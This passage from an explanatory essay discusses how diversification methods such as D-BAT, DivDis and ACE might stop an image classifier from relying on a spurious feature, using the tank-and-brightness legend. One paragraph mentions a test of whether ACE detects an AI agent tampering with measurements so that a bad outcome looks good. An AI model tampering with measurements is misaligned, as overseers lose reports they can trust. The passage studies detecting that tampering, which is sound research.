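In most of these tests, the features occupy different parts of the picture, whereas a tank and its brightness share the same pixels. The closest comparison is a D-BAT experiment with coloured digits, in which each class of digit had its own colour. When Pagliardini and colleagues randomised the colours, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while D-BAT reached 90.2%. In a variant with fewer classes, D-BAT reached 90.1% even though the unlabelled pictures showed different digits from the training and test pictures.

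This suggests that a feature spread over the whole object doesn't prevent a model from learning a second rule. But with ten colours assigned at random, about nine in ten unlabelled pictures break the link between colour and digit, which suits D-BAT unusually well. A few dark tanks among hundreds of sunny ones would be a harder test.

### What the unlabelled photographs must contain

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the unlabelled data. The test used pictures that joined digits to vehicles and varied the mix rate, which is how often the usual pairing broke. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points away from the mix rate that worked best for each method. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell towards chance, because the unlabelled pictures no longer distinguished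 classifying by digit from classifying by vehicle.

They also proved, for a simple two-dimensional example, that if every unlabelled point breaks the correlation, D-BAT finds the correct second rule but DivDis finds a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features. For the army, DivDis would produce a classifier that adds up evidence of tanks and evidence of brightness, much like a tilted CAV.

The army therefore needs photographs of dark tanks or bright forests, but they don't need labels. More pictures from the same two days would not help, but the army could leave a camera running near a training ground for a few months. In the legend, the army already has suitable pictures in the second batch. The network did no better than chance on that batch, so if it relied only on brightness, the mix rate there was about 50%.

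*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for methods that compare labelled data from several environments. If the shortcut doesn't vary distinguishably between environments, these methods can fail to identify the right features even with unlimited data. A few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. Likewise, photographs from one cloudy week might help the army more than photographs from a sunny summer.

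One kind of exception can be enough for Aligned AI's ACE. Daniels and colleagues also tested whether it could detect an AI agent tampering with measurements to make a bad outcome look good. Because the agent never tampered when the outcome was good, they used only one of the two sets in the loss. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one of two tasks but trailed it on the other. An army with pictures of dark tanks but none of bright, empty forests could try the same adjustment.

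Even if the unlabelled photographs contain no exceptions, a bound of 0.1 pushes the heads to disagree on about a tenth of the photographs. One head might learn to reject the tanks with the most foliage around them, which would give the user a meaningless second rule.

Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to choose the bound without labels. The user trains the system with several bounds and looks for where the loss on held-back data rises sharply, which should happen when the bound exceeds the true mix rate. If the loss rose as soon as the bound was above zero, that would be a sign that the army needed different photographs. The signal was very strong on artificial images but only moderately strong on real ones. They admit that their cut-off is somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it using the true mix rates and test results.

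### Why would the second rule be about tanks?

Even with suitable photographs, the heads could disagree for reasons unrelated to tanks. If the unlabelled pictures come from a new camera with visible grain, the second head could copy the brightness rule on clean pictures and reverse it on grainy ones. It would then fit all the labels and disagree with the first head on every unlabelled picture without detecting tanks.

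D-BAT would directly reward a classifier for recognising the unlabelled pictures and reversing every answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling the labelled pictures from the unlabelled ones is easier than learning a new feature. Aligned AI's ACE gives a classifier less incentive to reverse every answer, because it requires disagreement on only some of the pictures. But Daniels and colleagues list the same general problem among ACE's limitations, and suggest adding a penalty for representing the two sets of pictures differently.

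Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee that a set of classifiers includes an accurate one. Suppose the first of two unlabelled photographs shows a tank and the second shows a forest. Three classifiers could label them "forest, tank", "tank, tank" and "forest, forest". Every pair of classifiers disagrees on at least one photograph, but none gets both right. With n photographs, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that are just as diverse and still no better than chance.

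Real networks do better because their design and earlier training make some rules easier to learn than others, so the second rule is likely to be another fairly simple one. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. On two image collections, Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best network and the second best. A high score on ImageNet did not predict which network would do well. Training up to five classifiers instead of two did not meaningfully improve the results.

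Which network works best can also depend on the unlabelled pictures. Benoit and colleagues deliberately built two unlabelled sets for D-BAT while keeping the labelled pictures the same. With one set, a simple network scored 89% and a ResNet 57%. With the other, the simple network scored 55% and the ResNet 77%. Their study predates the paper on Aligned AI's ACE, so it didn't test whether that method is equally sensitive.

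The real tank detector had a considerable advantage because CLIP had almost certainly seen captioned pictures of tanks in all sorts of weather before Leask and colleagues retrained it. This made a rule based on tanks easy to learn. Armstrong concedes that a well-trained image recogniser could probably solve this benchmark anyway, simply because it had seen enough tanks and forests. A network trained from scratch on the army's photographs would be a stricter test. If that network had discarded the information about tanks, adding a second head without retraining the body would not recover it.

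Brightness may also be hard to recover because Aligned AI's ACE tends to place its boundaries where there are few pictures, on the assumption that human concepts also have gaps between them. There is a natural gap between pictures with a tank and pictures without one, but brightness varies continuously in photographs taken throughout the day. A commenter on HappyFaces suggested a simple alternative, sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and using the labels to work out what the clusters mean. That would have the same problem, since pictures of overcast afternoons would fall between the bright and dark clusters.

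### Choosing a classifier

Both classifiers fit the labels, so the algorithm can't determine from them which one the user intended. For HappyFaces, one user might want to detect emotions and another might want to read the text. The army clearly wants to detect tanks, but someone still has to specify which classifier does that.

Choosing between the heads takes very little labelling. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In their example of cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose the head. With four labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that trained on 128.

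Looking for pictures on which the first classifier had low confidence would not have found these. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be highly confident on the pictures it gets wrong. The tank detector might classify a tank at midnight as a forest with near certainty. A second classifier that relied on tanks would disagree, and that disagreement would flag the picture for someone to check.

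Lee and colleagues also suggest using heat maps to choose between heads, which requires no new labels. On pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, one head's map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. This would be risky for tanks, because the brightness head's map might also highlight a sunlit hull.

### An explanation by contrast

Leask and colleagues argue that the unlabelled photographs make it possible to find a better rule and help people understand the old one. A photograph of a dark tank that the old classifier rejects and the new one accepts shows an error and suggests its cause. Unlike a ranked list of concepts, it also shows what the old classifier does when brightness and tanks don't occur together.

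If the new classifier reliably detects tanks, the pattern of disagreements can also show how the old one combines brightness and tanks. An old classifier that relies on brightness alone would disagree with the new one about both tanks at dusk and sunny, empty woods. One that requires both brightness and a tank would disagree only about the tanks at dusk, and one that accepts either would disagree only about the woods. The auditor should look at many photographs of each kind, because the two most extreme disagreements could easily be unusual. For example, one dark tank might be hard to recognise for some other reason, such as snow on the hull.

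The comparison should also include the army's existing detector. Aligned AI's ACE, as Daniels and colleagues describe it, trains both heads together, so neither is guaranteed to behave exactly like that detector. If the auditor compared only the new heads, they would learn which rules fit the labels, but not which one the army's detector had learned. D-BAT trains its first model in the ordinary way and then keeps it fixed, so the army's detector could serve as that first model. Daniels and colleagues warn that training classifiers one after another works poorly when the first has no strong preference for one feature. This should be less of a problem for a detector that relies almost entirely on brightness.

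The auditor still has to identify the feature behind the disagreements. Leask and colleagues had built the brightness bias into their photographs, so they knew what to look for in the two pictures. Someone without that knowledge might see a grey sky, a lack of shadows or a different season. More photographs would help to rule out the season if they came from different times of year. To distinguish between sky, shadows and total light, the auditor would still have to edit the pictures.
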